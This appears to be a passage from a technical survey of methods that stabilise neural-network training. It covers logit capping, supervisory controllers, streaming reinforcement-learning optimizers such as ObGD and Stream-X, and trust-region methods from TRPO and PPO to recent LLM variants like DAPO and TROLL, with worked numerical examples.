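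Capping logits does not remove every source of instability. At the highest learning rate that *Musec* tested, plain Muon failed to converge at any model size. On one medium-sized model, adding QK-Clip lowered the loss but left it oscillating, whereas two methods that limit the strongest directions of the update gave smooth loss curves. On the smallest model, all the methods did about equally well at low learning rates, so the limits were useful only for training at a higher rate.

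Some models work normally with maximum logits far above 100. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished language model, before fine-tuning it further. The maximum changed by no more than 1% during fine-tuning with any of three optimizers. A cap of 100 would have cut the largest logits 48-fold and disrupted heads that were working normally. Even with looser caps set separately for each head, QK-Clip did harm when combined with the study's own optimizer, which kept shrinking a head after each clip.

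### Controllers above the optimizer

*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) describes a supervisory controller that checks the optimizer's updates and can undo them, without changing how the optimizer computes them. After each proposed update, the controller measures the loss on a small, fixed set of examples that the optimizer never trains on. If this probe loss exceeds its recent average by more than a tolerance ε, the controller rejects the update and restores the weights and the optimizer's running averages from the last accepted update.

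In runs of only 250 updates, Or tested it on an image classifier, ResNet-18, and on a small language model that learned to predict the next letter of a repeated phrase. Starting at update 120, he multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten updates, and he repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. The controlled runs had lower peaks in the probe loss and recovered faster than unprotected ones. A simpler rule based on the training loss reacted late and raised many false alarms. With 16 probe examples and batches of 128, the checks added less than 4.5% overhead to the image runs.

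The fault Or injected is easy for existing limits to handle. It changes only the length of the gradient, so ordinary clipping would have removed most of it, but Or did not include clipping among his baselines. His runs also used AdamW. With its default settings and otherwise steady gradients, ten gradients magnified 300-fold produce steps of at most about 2.3 times the learning rate. But they also inflate v, the running average of squared gradients, so much that after their momentum fades, ordinary steps are more than 50 times too small for the rest of the run. The slow recovery of the unprotected runs may therefore be due as much to Adam's averages as to damaged weights.

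Or's proof shows that no accepted update can push the probe loss more than ε above its running average. But the average follows the loss upward. If each new reading enters the average with weight α, a loss that climbs by αε or less per update never triggers a rollback. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the loss could rise by 5 over 100 updates. The controller catches sudden faults but can miss slow ones, like the gradual drift that made early adaptive flight controllers fail. It would also be harder to run at scale. Kimi K2's weights alone take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, and Or acknowledges that keeping consistent copies across many machines would need extra coordination.

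The supervisor does more in *AI Training Manager* (Rao and Advani, 2026), where a language model, GPT-5.4, reads measurements from a training run and proposes new settings, such as a different learning rate. It cannot edit the weights. A separate program checks every proposal against an absolute range for each setting and a maximum change per decision, and a proposal that fails twice has no effect. These limits resemble the window around the F-15 network's corrections.

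In one test, a six-layer language model trained on only 2,000 short stories, few enough for it to memorise. Its loss on unseen stories ended at 1.97 with fixed settings and 0.90 with the manager, which strengthened the measures against memorising. In a second test, a simulated robot arm learned to reach targets under two sets of deliberately poor training settings. With the manager, the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from 41% to 71% where the settings were too cautious, and from 12% to 76% where they were too aggressive. For this task the manager could also roll the arm's policy back to a saved version.

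Rao and Advani ran each condition with three seeds and compared the manager with leaving the same bad settings unchanged. They say they did not aim to beat specialised methods. In the story test, simply keeping the version of the model with the lowest loss on unseen stories would have avoided the later collapse. Like Or's experiments, theirs show that such a controller can work on a small model with a known fault. They are too small to show whether a laboratory should trust one with a run like Kimi K2's, where faults are rarer and nobody knows their cause in advance.

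### Smooth runs that learn the wrong thing

The memorising model in that test had gradient clipping at a norm of 1 throughout. With fixed settings, its training loss, which measures only how well a model fits the data it trains on, fell to 0.12. That would look like success on a chart of numerical stability, but the model's predictions on new stories got worse.

These methods can also let a model learn harmful behaviour. If the training text contains working instructions for fraud, a model lowers its loss by learning to reproduce them, and its gradients need not be unusually large. The attention logits can stay well below the cap, in which case QK-Clip would not act. Or's controller would accept the updates as long as the probe loss did not jump, and if the probe examples contained similar text, learning it would lower that loss. Moonshot dealt with such behaviour in a separate stage after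 the main run, using prompts about violence, fraud and discrimination, and a second model that searched for ways around the safeguards.

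## Robots and game players that learn from every single observation

A large language model averages each update over millions of tokens, so one odd sentence has little influence. Robots and game-playing programs can instead learn from each observation as it arrives and then discard it, much as the X-15's controller did with its sensor readings. This approach, called streaming learning, suits small on-board computers and lets a machine start adapting as soon as its surroundings change. But a single misleading observation can determine a whole update.

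### Predictions, errors and traces

These systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from numerical rewards, such as points in a game or metres walked. The program usually learns a value function V, which predicts how much reward is still to come from a given state. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ.

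The program does not have to wait for the end of the game to check a prediction. One step later, it has received a reward r and can make a new prediction from the new state s′. The difference between this better-informed estimate and the old one is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a program predicts 10 more points, scores 1, and then predicts 12 from the next position. With γ = 0.99, the error is 1 + 0.99 × 12 − 10 = 2.88. The first prediction was too low, so the update raises it. In actor-critic methods, the same error also trains the policy by making an action more likely if it turned out better than predicted. In Q-learning, the program predicts a separate value for each action and mostly takes the action with the highest value.

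The action that earned a reward may lie many steps back. An eligibility trace handles this with one extra number per weight, a fading sum of past gradients:

z ← γλz + g

Here g is the gradient of the latest prediction, and λ sets how quickly older gradients fade. The update is w ← w + αδz, where α is the learning rate. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8, the trace keeps 79% of its value at each step, so a prediction made ten steps ago still receives about a tenth of the correction. If successive gradients point the same way, the trace grows to approach 4.8 times the size of a single gradient, and the updates grow with it.

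### Why one observation at a time is dangerous

Most modern systems store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from random batches of it. Suppose one observation in a batch of 256 produces a gradient 100 times the usual size, in the same direction as the others. The average gradient is then only 39% larger than normal. A program that learns from that observation alone makes an update 100 times too large. Consecutive observations also resemble each other. When a robot topples to the left, nearly all its observations for about a second are of that fall, and the resulting run of similar updates can distort its predictions for other situations.

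Adam's slow running averages protect poorly against sudden large gradients. After a long run of small gradients, a very large one can move a weight by about 30 times the learning rate over a few dozen updates. Such gradients are rare in a large training run but routine in a stream of single observations.

Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, named the resulting failure the "stream barrier". For the paper's 2026 edition, they tested for it on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, such as making a jointed figure walk. They tried 30 configurations of each standard method on every task, using both classic streaming algorithms and modern ones with their buffers removed. They then ran the best configuration for each task 30 more times, for longer. Even then, the unbuffered methods stayed close to random play on the typical task. A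 conventional Q-learning system with a buffer of a million observations reached a median of 0.67 on the Atari games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the best result of any method tested.

The group's Stream-X methods learned in both sets of tasks with one fixed configuration per algorithm. They combine eligibility traces with an update limit, standardised observations and rewards, a network that starts with most of its weights at zero, and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network on a standard scale. The baselines lacked some or all of these, so the comparison tests the whole combination. The group developed its settings on five of the 50 control tasks and kept those five in the results. For Atari, it chose its settings on a simplified set of games, so the Atari result is the cleaner test.

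When the researchers removed one ingredient at a time, the effect depended on the task. Without the update limit, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant became severely unstable and its performance collapsed. In the racing game Enduro, only removing the limit clearly hurt performance. A simulated humanoid depended more on layer normalisation and standardised observations than on the limit. The limit seems to be necessary for some of these tasks and insufficient for others.

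### ObGD, a limit on the whole update

The 2024 edition used an optimizer called Overshooting-bounded Gradient Descent, or ObGD. An update overshoots if it corrects a prediction so strongly that the error changes sign. One way to prevent this is to try a step, check the result, and shrink the step until it is acceptable. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, describe ObGD as a one-step approximation of that search. It shrinks the step size in advance, according to the size of the error and of the trace:

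α ← min(1/(κ·max(|δ|, 1)·‖z‖₁), α)

The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the trace, and κ sets how strict the limit is. With α = 1, κ = 2, an error of 10 and ‖z‖₁ = 5, the step size falls from 1 to 1/(2 × 10 × 5) = 0.01. This reduces the combined change in the weights from 10 × 5 = 50 to 0.5.

The second figure is a general ceiling on the combined movement of all the weights. That movement is α|δ|‖z‖₁, and substituting the limited step size shows that it can never exceed 1/κ. An error of 10 and an error of 1,000 therefore lead to the same total movement. This protects the network from a faulty sensor reading, but it also means that a robot learns no more from its first fall down a flight of stairs than from a mildly surprising event.

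ObGD has a second drawback in large networks, because it limits the combined size of the changes to all the weights. If 10,000 weights have equal entries in the trace, each may move by at most 0.00005 when κ = 2. With a million such weights, the limit for each falls to 0.0000005. Elsayed and colleagues replaced ObGD in the current edition for this reason.

ObGD can also interfere with additional training signals. A streaming program uses each observation once, so it needs a lot of experience. Nilaksh and colleagues tried to get more from each observation by also training the network to predict its own internal representation of the next few states. This helped two streaming agents that used ordinary gradient descent, though one of them improved on most rather than all of the Atari games tested. It did not work with the agent that used ObGD until the group added a step to remove conflicts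 between the two sets of gradients.

### A separate limit for each weight

The current edition of Stream-X limits every weight on its own. For each weight, the optimizer computes the proposed change u = δz and keeps a slowly fading record of the largest recent change:

v ← max(βv, |u|)

w ← w + αu/v

Since v is at least as large as |u|, the ratio u/v lies between −1 and 1, so no weight can move by more than α in one update, for any finite error or trace. Elsayed and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to show that RMSProp, which divides by a running average, allows a step of up to 31.6α at a decay rate of 0.999. RMSProp allows larger steps because only a thousandth of the new squared gradient enters its average, whereas v rises to a new maximum immediately.

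A bound on each weight's movement still lets the network's total movement grow with the number of weights. In the Atari experiments α was 0.0003, so a million weights that all moved by the maximum would travel a combined distance of 300, compared with 0.5 under ObGD. Both limits also apply only to a single step. Under the per-weight bound, a weight that moved by the maximum in the same direction at each of the 50 million updates in an Atari run could move by 15,000.

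The running maximum, v, makes the optimizer less responsive after a large error. Suppose a weight's proposed changes normally have size 1 and one has size 100. The optimizer limits that update to α, but v rises to 100. With an illustrative decay of β = 0.9, the next ordinary update is only 1/90 of its normal size, and after ten steps it is still about 1/35. Ordinary updates return to full size after about 44 steps. At the actual setting of β = 0.99995, v takes about 13,900 steps to halve, and the same spike would suppress ordinary updates for about 92,000 steps, nearly 2% of a control run of 5 million steps. A spike caused by a sensor fault would therefore slow the robot's learning for no benefit, and one caused by a leg breaking would slow it just when the robot needs to learn fast.

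In one experiment, at least, this did not prevent adaptation. The group switched the friction under the Ant robot between high and very low every 2 million steps, without telling the program. Over ten periods and 60 runs, the streaming method recovered after every change, and each time a friction level returned, it did at least as well as it had the previous time. SAC, which keeps a buffer of a million observations, learned well at the first friction level but collapsed at the first change and never recovered. Old experience in the buffer may explain the initial collapse, but by the end of each period the buffer held only new experience. PPO, which learns from short batches of recent experience and limits how far each update changes the policy, did not collapse, but it did not improve when a friction level returned, as the streaming method did.

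The scores came from the last quarter of each period, after 1.5 million steps on the current floor, so they don't show whether the program remembered how to walk on each floor or learned again each time. The experiment also compares complete methods, so the advantage may come from any part of Stream-X.

The group also ran Stream-X on hardware. On a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, a program learned to play Pong from pixels, and its share of wins rose from about 45% to 97% over 500,000 steps. A physical four-legged robot learned over 11 hours to face a given direction in a laboratory where people came and went and the daylight faded. It had a persistent error after 6 hours, but the error had nearly disappeared by 10 hours.

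### Choosing the result of an update

Both of these limits act on the weights, so they control the network's output only indirectly. In *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) first choose how much the output should change, then solve for the step size that produces this change.

For a prediction without a trace, an update moves the weights by αδg. To a first approximation, the prediction V(s) then moves by αδ‖g‖², where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the gradient. If the method should remove a fraction η of the error, the step size must be:

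α = η/‖g‖²

The remaining error is (1 − η)δ. This is the one-weight model with ‖g‖² in place of the curvature, except that the learning rate now changes to keep the factor constant. Suppose a prediction is 10, its target is 14 and η is 0.5. The new prediction should be about 12, whether the gradient is steep or flat. The step size is 0.0625 if ‖g‖² is 8, and 25 if ‖g‖² is 0.02.

The method depends on a straight-line approximation, so the actual change can differ from the intended one. The group measured the ratio between the two on three simulated robots, with traces switched off. For policy updates, the ratio lay between 0.94 and 1.03 in all but the most extreme 2% of cases. For predictions, the range was 0.88 to 1.07.

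The method controls the change in the logarithm of the probability of the action just taken, because a policy has no target to move towards. The intended change is ηA/Ā, where the advantage A measures how much better the action was than expected, and Ā is the running average of A's absolute value. With the recommended η of 0.05, an action's probability rises from 0.20 to about 0.21 when A equals Ā. For small changes, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about half the average squared change in log-probability, or 0.00125 in this case.

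This sets a typical size for policy changes but does not cap them. If an advantage is 20 times the average, the intended change is 1 instead of 0.05, and the action's probability would jump from 0.20 to about 0.54 in one update. The method clips temporal-difference errors, but only at 20 times their root mean square, which is never smaller than their average size, so an advantage of 20 times the average passes through unchanged. Sharifnassab and colleagues accept such large changes because a fixed cap would stop the size of the change from reflecting how good the action was. In their tests, removing the clipping made almost no difference.

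Intentional updates scored higher than ObGD on the simulated Ant (5,513 against 4,898) and on a humanoid (6,227 against 4,920). The difference was much larger when the researchers stopped rescaling the rewards. Ant then scored 5,423 with intentional updates and 558 with ObGD. This is probably because ObGD treats all errors above 1 alike. When rewards are large, nearly every error exceeds 1, so ObGD's updates no longer reflect which errors matter. Intentional updates measure each error against recent errors, so multiplying all the rewards by 100 should change little.

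The new method can cause large unintended changes to predictions in other states, because all states share the same weights. When the gradient is small, the weights must move a long way to produce the intended change. For example, if the gradient has length 0.1, the error is 1 and η is 0.5, the weights move by a distance of 5. In another state, where the gradient has length 2, that move could change the prediction by up to 10. The group designed a guard that keeps the step size from growing so much when gradients are unusually small, but it did not improve results in their tests.

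Normalising by the gradient can also favour the wrong action. Suppose two actions have advantages of 2 and 1, and their gradients have squared lengths of 4 and 1. Dividing gives 0.5 and 1, so the worse action gets the stronger push. Sharifnassab and colleagues saw no harm from this in practice and left a correction for later work. The shared settings did cause trouble on a task in which a simulated finger turns an object, where learning was unstable in many runs until the group reduced η to a fifth of its usual value for both the policy and the predictions.

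### A walking robot that has to adapt

Most of these experiments train a network from scratch. A deployed robot would more likely start with a working policy and have to adjust it when something changed. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*. Their simulated four-legged robot, the ANYmal C, had to walk to within 0.35 metres of a goal. They first trained a policy with PPO on many simulations in parallel, then switched to streaming learning for 500,000 steps on the familiar task and another 1.5 million steps after a sudden change.

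The experiments used three changes. In the broken-leg test, the three commands to the back left leg had no effect. In the goal-shift test, the area where goals appeared moved 3 units along one axis. In the slippery-floor test, the friction coefficient fell from 0.3 to a reported −1.8. A negative coefficient has no ordinary physical meaning, so it is unclear what kind of floor this represents.

Every 10,000 steps, the group froze the weights and measured the share of 50 attempts that succeeded. It repeated every run with five random seeds. Each table cell lists the highest success rate after the change, then the average, and, where the group reported it, the average difference between consecutive evaluations.

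| Method | Broken leg | Goal shift | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.188 / 0.080 / 0.039 | 0.108 / 0.026 / 0.024 | 0.032 / 0.003 / 0.004 |
| ObGD | 0.936 / 0.644 / 0.124 | 0.808 / 0.306 / 0.099 | 0.420 / 0.113 / 0.059 |
| AdaptiveObGD | 0.968 / 0.747 / 0.067 | 0.656 / 0.181 / 0.046 | 0.368 / 0.097 / 0.032 |
| AdaptiveObGD with continual backpropagation | 0.920 / 0.697 / 0.067 | 0.604 / 0.246 / 0.066 | 0.344 / 0.147 / 0.045 |
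| AdaptiveObGD with layer normalisation | 0.864 / 0.538 / 0.062 | 0.848 / 0.436 / 0.063 | 0.676 / 0.278 / 0.061 |
| PPO in batches | 0.412 / 0.111 | 0.060 / 0.008 | 0.004 / 0.000 |
| PPO in batches, without the familiar period | 0.492 / 0.163 | 0.088 / 0.014 | 0.040 / 0.002 |

AdaptiveObGD rescales each weight's part of the update by a running average, as Adam does, and then applies ObGD's limit. Continual backpropagation resets the network's least useful units from time to time. Without further learning, the original policy succeeded in 6% of attempts with a broken leg and in none after the other two changes.

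The four methods with bounded steps all adapted much better than Adam or PPO. When the robot had a broken leg, ObGD and AdaptiveObGD both reached success rates above 90% in some evaluations. No method did as well on the slippery floor, where the best average was 0.278.

After the goal shift, ObGD reached a higher maximum success rate than AdaptiveObGD (0.808 against 0.656), but its success rate also changed more between evaluations (by 0.099 against 0.046). This variation may explain part of the higher maximum, since the maximum is the best of 150 evaluations and a more erratic policy is more likely to score high once by chance. ObGD's average was also higher (0.306 against 0.181), although results varied widely across the five seeds. For someone who relies on the robot, the variation between evaluations matters as much as the maximum, because a policy that works at one evaluation may fail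 at the next.

Low variation can also mean that nothing has been learned. Adam had the steadiest results in all three tests because it barely recovered. Its average success rate after the goal shift was 0.026. At that rate, chance alone would make evaluations of 50 attempts vary by about 0.024, which matches the variation the group measured. ObGD's average was 0.306, and chance would account for at most about 0.07 of its measured variation of 0.099, so the policy itself must have been changing between evaluations.

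Adam and ObGD differed in more than the limit, so the gap between them does not show how much the limit contributed. Both versions of ObGD used eligibility traces, which pass credit back to earlier actions, but the version with Adam did not. The group had also tuned Adam until it no longer collapsed on the familiar task, which probably favoured small steps, but ran ObGD at its default settings. An experiment that isolated the limit's effect would give Adam the same traces or run ObGD without the limit.

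Layer normalisation gave the best results on the goal shift and the slippery floor, but the worst of the four bounded methods on the broken leg. It also started from different pretrained weights, because the group had to include the normalisation in the original training. Continual backpropagation was the first to recover after the goal shift, but it had lost the most performance during the familiar period, when there was nothing new to learn.

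Vitchutripop and colleagues deliberately did not study forgetting. After each change, they tested the robot only under the new conditions. A robot that has learned to walk on three working legs may have lost the ability to walk on four, so it could walk worse after the damaged leg is repaired. The results show how much plasticity these methods allow, and the familiar period shows that the methods can keep a policy roughly intact while the task stays the same. The study did not measure how much of an earlier ability remains after the policy has changed.

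### Weaker results with arms and hands

The same group repeated the experiment on two object-handling tasks. The settings that had worked for walking made all the policies diverge quickly, even before anything had changed, and the researchers had to retune κ extensively for every method. This suggests that a limit tuned on one robot may not be safe on another.

In the first task, a robot arm pushed a cube to a goal that had moved 0.15 units to one side. AdaptiveObGD with layer normalisation reached a success rate of 0.784, compared with 0.496 for AdaptiveObGD alone and 0.396 for each of the other two methods. But every method's success rate peaked soon after the goal moved and then fell to about 0.2, even though the task stayed the same and the limit bounded every step.

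The second task required a humanoid robot to carry a box between two tables with some of its arm and finger joints stuck or stiff. The original policy still succeeded in 8% of attempts. With layer normalisation, the best evaluations averaged about 25% and the overall average was 12%. The other three methods averaged between 5% and 7%, slightly worse than the original policy with no further learning. The policy must set more than twice as many commands for the humanoid as for the four-legged robot, and the group suspects that single observations are too noisy to guide learning on a task this complex.

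## Keeping each new policy close to the last one

The same change in weights can greatly alter a policy's choices in one situation and barely affect them in another. Suppose a policy turns left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), where w is a weight and x is a sensor reading. If the reading is 100, moving w from 0.03 to −0.03 cuts the probability of turning left from 95% to 5%. If the reading is 1, the same update cuts it by only 1.5 percentage points.

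A bad update also spoils the data for the next one. An image classifier that gets worse still trains on the same pictures, but a robot gathers its own experience, so a policy that makes it fall produces a batch of falls. Suppose an update cuts the probability of a useful action to 0.01% at each step, and the robot takes 2,048 steps before it learns again. About four in five such batches will not include the action at all, and so will contain no evidence that it is useful. Trust-region methods therefore limit how far each update may move the policy from the one that gathered the data.

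### A guarantee of improvement

In 2002, Kakade and Langford studied updates that mix a little of a new policy into the old one. They showed that if the mixture follows the new policy with probability α, the possible error in its estimated performance grows only with α². Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any two policies:

η(new) ≥ L(new) − C × max KL(old‖new)

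Here η is a policy's true performance, the total discounted reward it can expect. L estimates this from the old policy's experience. It starts from the old policy's performance and adds the advantages of the new policy's choices in the states that the old policy visited. The estimate leaves out that the new policy will visit other states. A robot that starts to run, for example, will lose its balance in ways it never did while walking. The last term allows for this error. It takes the KL divergence in the state where the two policies differ most and multiplies it by a constant:

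C = 4γA/(1 − γ)²

A is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state, and γ is the discount factor.

If the new policy is identical to the old one, the divergence is zero and L equals the old policy's true performance. Maximizing the right-hand side therefore always gives at least that value, and the resulting policy's true performance is at least as high. Repeating the procedure never makes the policy worse, provided the program has the exact value of every advantage.

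The constant C covers the worst case, in which the policies differ by the maximum amount everywhere and each difference does as much harm as possible. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times the largest advantage. The estimated gain from an update is at most about 141 times the largest advantage times the square root of the divergence, so the penalty exceeds any possible gain once the divergence is above about 0.000013. Within that limit, an action with a probability of 50% can rise to 50.25%.

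Schulman and colleagues' practical method, TRPO, drops the constant. It maximises L while keeping the KL divergence below a chosen limit δ, and it averages the divergence over the states visited instead of taking the maximum. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later tuned TRPO on three simulated robots and arrived at limits from 0.04 to 0.13, thousands of times looser than the theory allows. At a limit of 0.07, an action's probability can rise from 50% to 68% in one update.

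With these changes, improvement is no longer guaranteed. The average divergence can be small even if the policy changes drastically in a rare state. For example, if one state in 1,000 has a divergence of 10 and the rest do not change, the average is 0.01. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proved a weaker guarantee, that an update can make the policy worse by at most an amount that depends on δ. In Schulman and colleagues' experiments, TRPO still usually improved from one update to the next.

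### How PPO clips its objective

TRPO needs information about the curvature of the divergence, which is expensive to compute for large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a change to the objective that takes a few lines of code. PPO first runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience and estimates the advantage A of each action taken. For each of those actions it then tracks the ratio r between the action's new probability and its old one, and maximises the average of:

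min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function leaves r, the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, unchanged between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and replaces it with the nearer limit outside that range. With the usual ε of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose an action has an advantage of 2 and an old probability of 0.5. Raising the probability to 0.6 increases r times the advantage from 2 to 2.4. Raising it to 0.7 would give 2.8 without clipping, but the clipped value is still 2.4, so going past 0.6 brings no further gain. If the advantage is −2 instead, lowering the probability below 0.4 brings no further gain.

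Because PPO takes the minimum, clipping applies only to changes that look like improvements. If the probability of the bad action has risen to 0.7, the term is the unclipped −2.8, not the clipped −2.4, so the gradient still lowers that probability. PPO makes several passes over the batch, often ten, and then collects new data with the updated policy, which becomes the old policy for the next round.

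Schulman and colleagues compared this rule with others on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result, clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82. A tighter limit of 0.1 scored 0.76, and a looser one of 0.3 scored 0.70. The best KL penalty, with its strength adjusted after each batch to hit a target divergence, scored 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39, because on one task the policy became much worse than random.

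The cap of 1.2 on the ratio lets the probability of a common action rise much more than that of a rare one. An action with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. If each action has a single alternative, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.02 in the first case and 0.0002 in the second. The cap has no effect on an action with probability 0.9, since 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1.

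### How far clipped policies still move

Many researchers credited clipping for PPO's advantage over TRPO. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by separating it from nine other features of the standard PPO code, such as rescaling the rewards and observations, lowering the learning rate during training, and clipping gradients. Most of these are absent from TRPO, though nothing prevents its use with them. The group trained at least 80 agents for each result:

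| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with them | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with a tuned set of them but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The extra features raised the reward on every task, whichever method used them. With these features, PPO earned more reward than TRPO on Walker2d, about the same on Hopper and clearly less on Humanoid. PPO without clipping matched full PPO on Humanoid and came close on Hopper, but earned less on Walker2d.

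Different settings explain why this result seems to conflict with the score of −0.39 in the original paper. Schulman and colleagues removed the clipping and left the other settings alone. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version separately, which led to learning rates 5.5 times lower than PPO's on Walker2d and 7.5 times lower on Humanoid. The tuned version also used gradient clipping for all three robots, while the tuned PPO did not. These settings still limited the policy's updates, but they did so by limiting changes to the weights.

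The group also measured how much well-tuned PPO changed its policy on Humanoid. The largest probability ratios for individual actions regularly exceeded the clipping limit, but the average change stayed small. The average KL divergence between successive policies remained below 0.07, the limit that TRPO used.

Clipping only removes the incentive to move the policy farther, so it doesn't cap how far the policy can move. Every ratio is 1 at the start of each batch, so clipping has no effect on the first update, however large it is. If that update pushes an action's ratio past the limit in the favoured direction, the action's gradient becomes zero and nothing pulls the ratio back. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) also notes this gap. Gradients from other actions continue to move the shared weights, and so does momentum. If a weight's gradient was steady and then vanishes, Adam still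 moves the weight by the equivalent of about nine more ordinary steps.

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) concludes that clipping does not strictly bound either the ratio or the divergence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to track the approximate KL divergence during PPO training, because a policy can change destructively even with clipping.

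### DAPO and the growth of rare words

For a language model, each token is an action, chosen from a vocabulary that may exceed 100,000 entries. Most developers who train such models to reason use a variant of PPO called GRPO, which generates several answers to the same question and scores each relative to the group. For example, the reward on a maths problem might be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, every token in a correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7, and every token in a wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.6.

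If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the answers need to vary. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, found that they became less varied during training with plain GRPO. The model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell quickly, and some groups of answers became nearly identical.

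The researchers suspected that the upper clip was the cause. A token that begins an unusual line of reasoning may have a probability of 0.01, which can rise only to 0.012 per batch, while a token at 0.9 can become almost certain. The tokens that hit the upper limit did have low probabilities, below 0.2 on average. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, a change the team calls Clip-Higher. It keeps the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it could push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero. After the change, entropy stayed higher and answers were more varied.

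The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 17,000 maths problems with whole-number answers. Each round used 512 problems with 16 answers apiece, followed by 16 updates. The test was the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with results averaged over 32 attempts. The researchers added their changes one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
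| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring answers cut off for length | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 |
| + a gradual penalty for excessive length | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + replacing questions whose answers were all right or all wrong | 50 |

Clip-Higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points gained. Adding the changes in a different order might have given it more or less. The table also has only one score for each version, so the contribution could be partly chance. The evidence for its effect on diversity is more direct, because the team plotted entropy with and without it. But more diversity is not always better, since very high entropy often comes with gibberish and repetition, according to *DAPO*.

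The team also removed GRPO's KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from it. No version in the table tests this change on its own.

### Other trust regions for language models

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that raising the upper clip doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that the ratio for one sampled token is a poor measure of how far the whole distribution has moved. They prefer to measure total variation, the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others. For example, PPO clips a token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 because its ratio is 100, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. If a token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 19% has moved, but PPO doesn't clip it because its ratio is 0.81.

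Sampling adds to the problem because PPO's ratio depends on which token was sampled, which makes it noisy. Suppose all the probability lost by the second token goes to a single alternative, which rises from 0.01 to 0.20. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred, the old policy produces the common token, and the ratio is within PPO's limits. The other time, the ratio is 20. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar criticism and links this noise to clipping that starts too early and to collapsing exploration.

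The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can also compute slightly different probabilities, even with identical weights. For a rare token, a tiny difference makes a large ratio. For example, 0.00002 instead of 0.00001 gives a ratio of 2. PPO may then clip a token whose probability training has not changed.

Qi and colleagues also derived a version of the improvement guarantee for language models, where the penalty grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. For DAPO's longest answers of 20,480 tokens, with rewards between −1 and 1, an update could shift at most about 0.0003% of the probability at any token if the penalty is to stay below 0.01. As with TRPO, the theory supports limiting divergence, but the limit it gives is too small to use.

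DPPO stops pushing a token's probability away from its old value once the estimated divergence between the new and old policies exceeds a threshold. In the DPPO paper's tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, training was more stable than with GRPO and AIME scores were higher. Comparing the entire vocabulary at every token would take too much memory, so DPPO approximates the divergence. The simplest approximation uses only the change in the sampled token's probability, so it can miss shifts among the other tokens. If the sampled token stays at 0.4 while two alternatives swap probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, 40% of the probability has moved, but the estimated divergence is zero.

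*BandPO* (2026) keeps clipping but derives the limits for each token from a divergence, so they depend on the token's probability. The choice of divergence matters a great deal for rare tokens. The table compares three limits for a choice between two tokens, all set so that a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6:

| Change | Ratio within 20% | KL divergence up to 0.02 | Total variation up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
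| Highest value from 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Highest value from 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.11 |
| Lowest value from 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Compared with clipping, both divergences let a rare token's probability rise more and a dominant token's probability fall less. This helps a model discover an unusual step in a proof, but it would equally help the model learn a harmful phrase that happened to be rewarded.

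*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) enforces a KL limit at each token. If the updated distribution is too far from the old one, TROLL replaces it for training with the closest distribution inside the limit, which is a weighted geometric average of the two, rescaled to sum to 1. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and the weights are equal, an old probability of 0.5 and a new one of 0.9 combine to 0.75. Unlike clipping, this replacement preserves gradients for tokens that have moved past the limit. To save memory, TROLL works with only the most likely tokens, 5 to 10 of which usually hold more than 99.99% of the probability.

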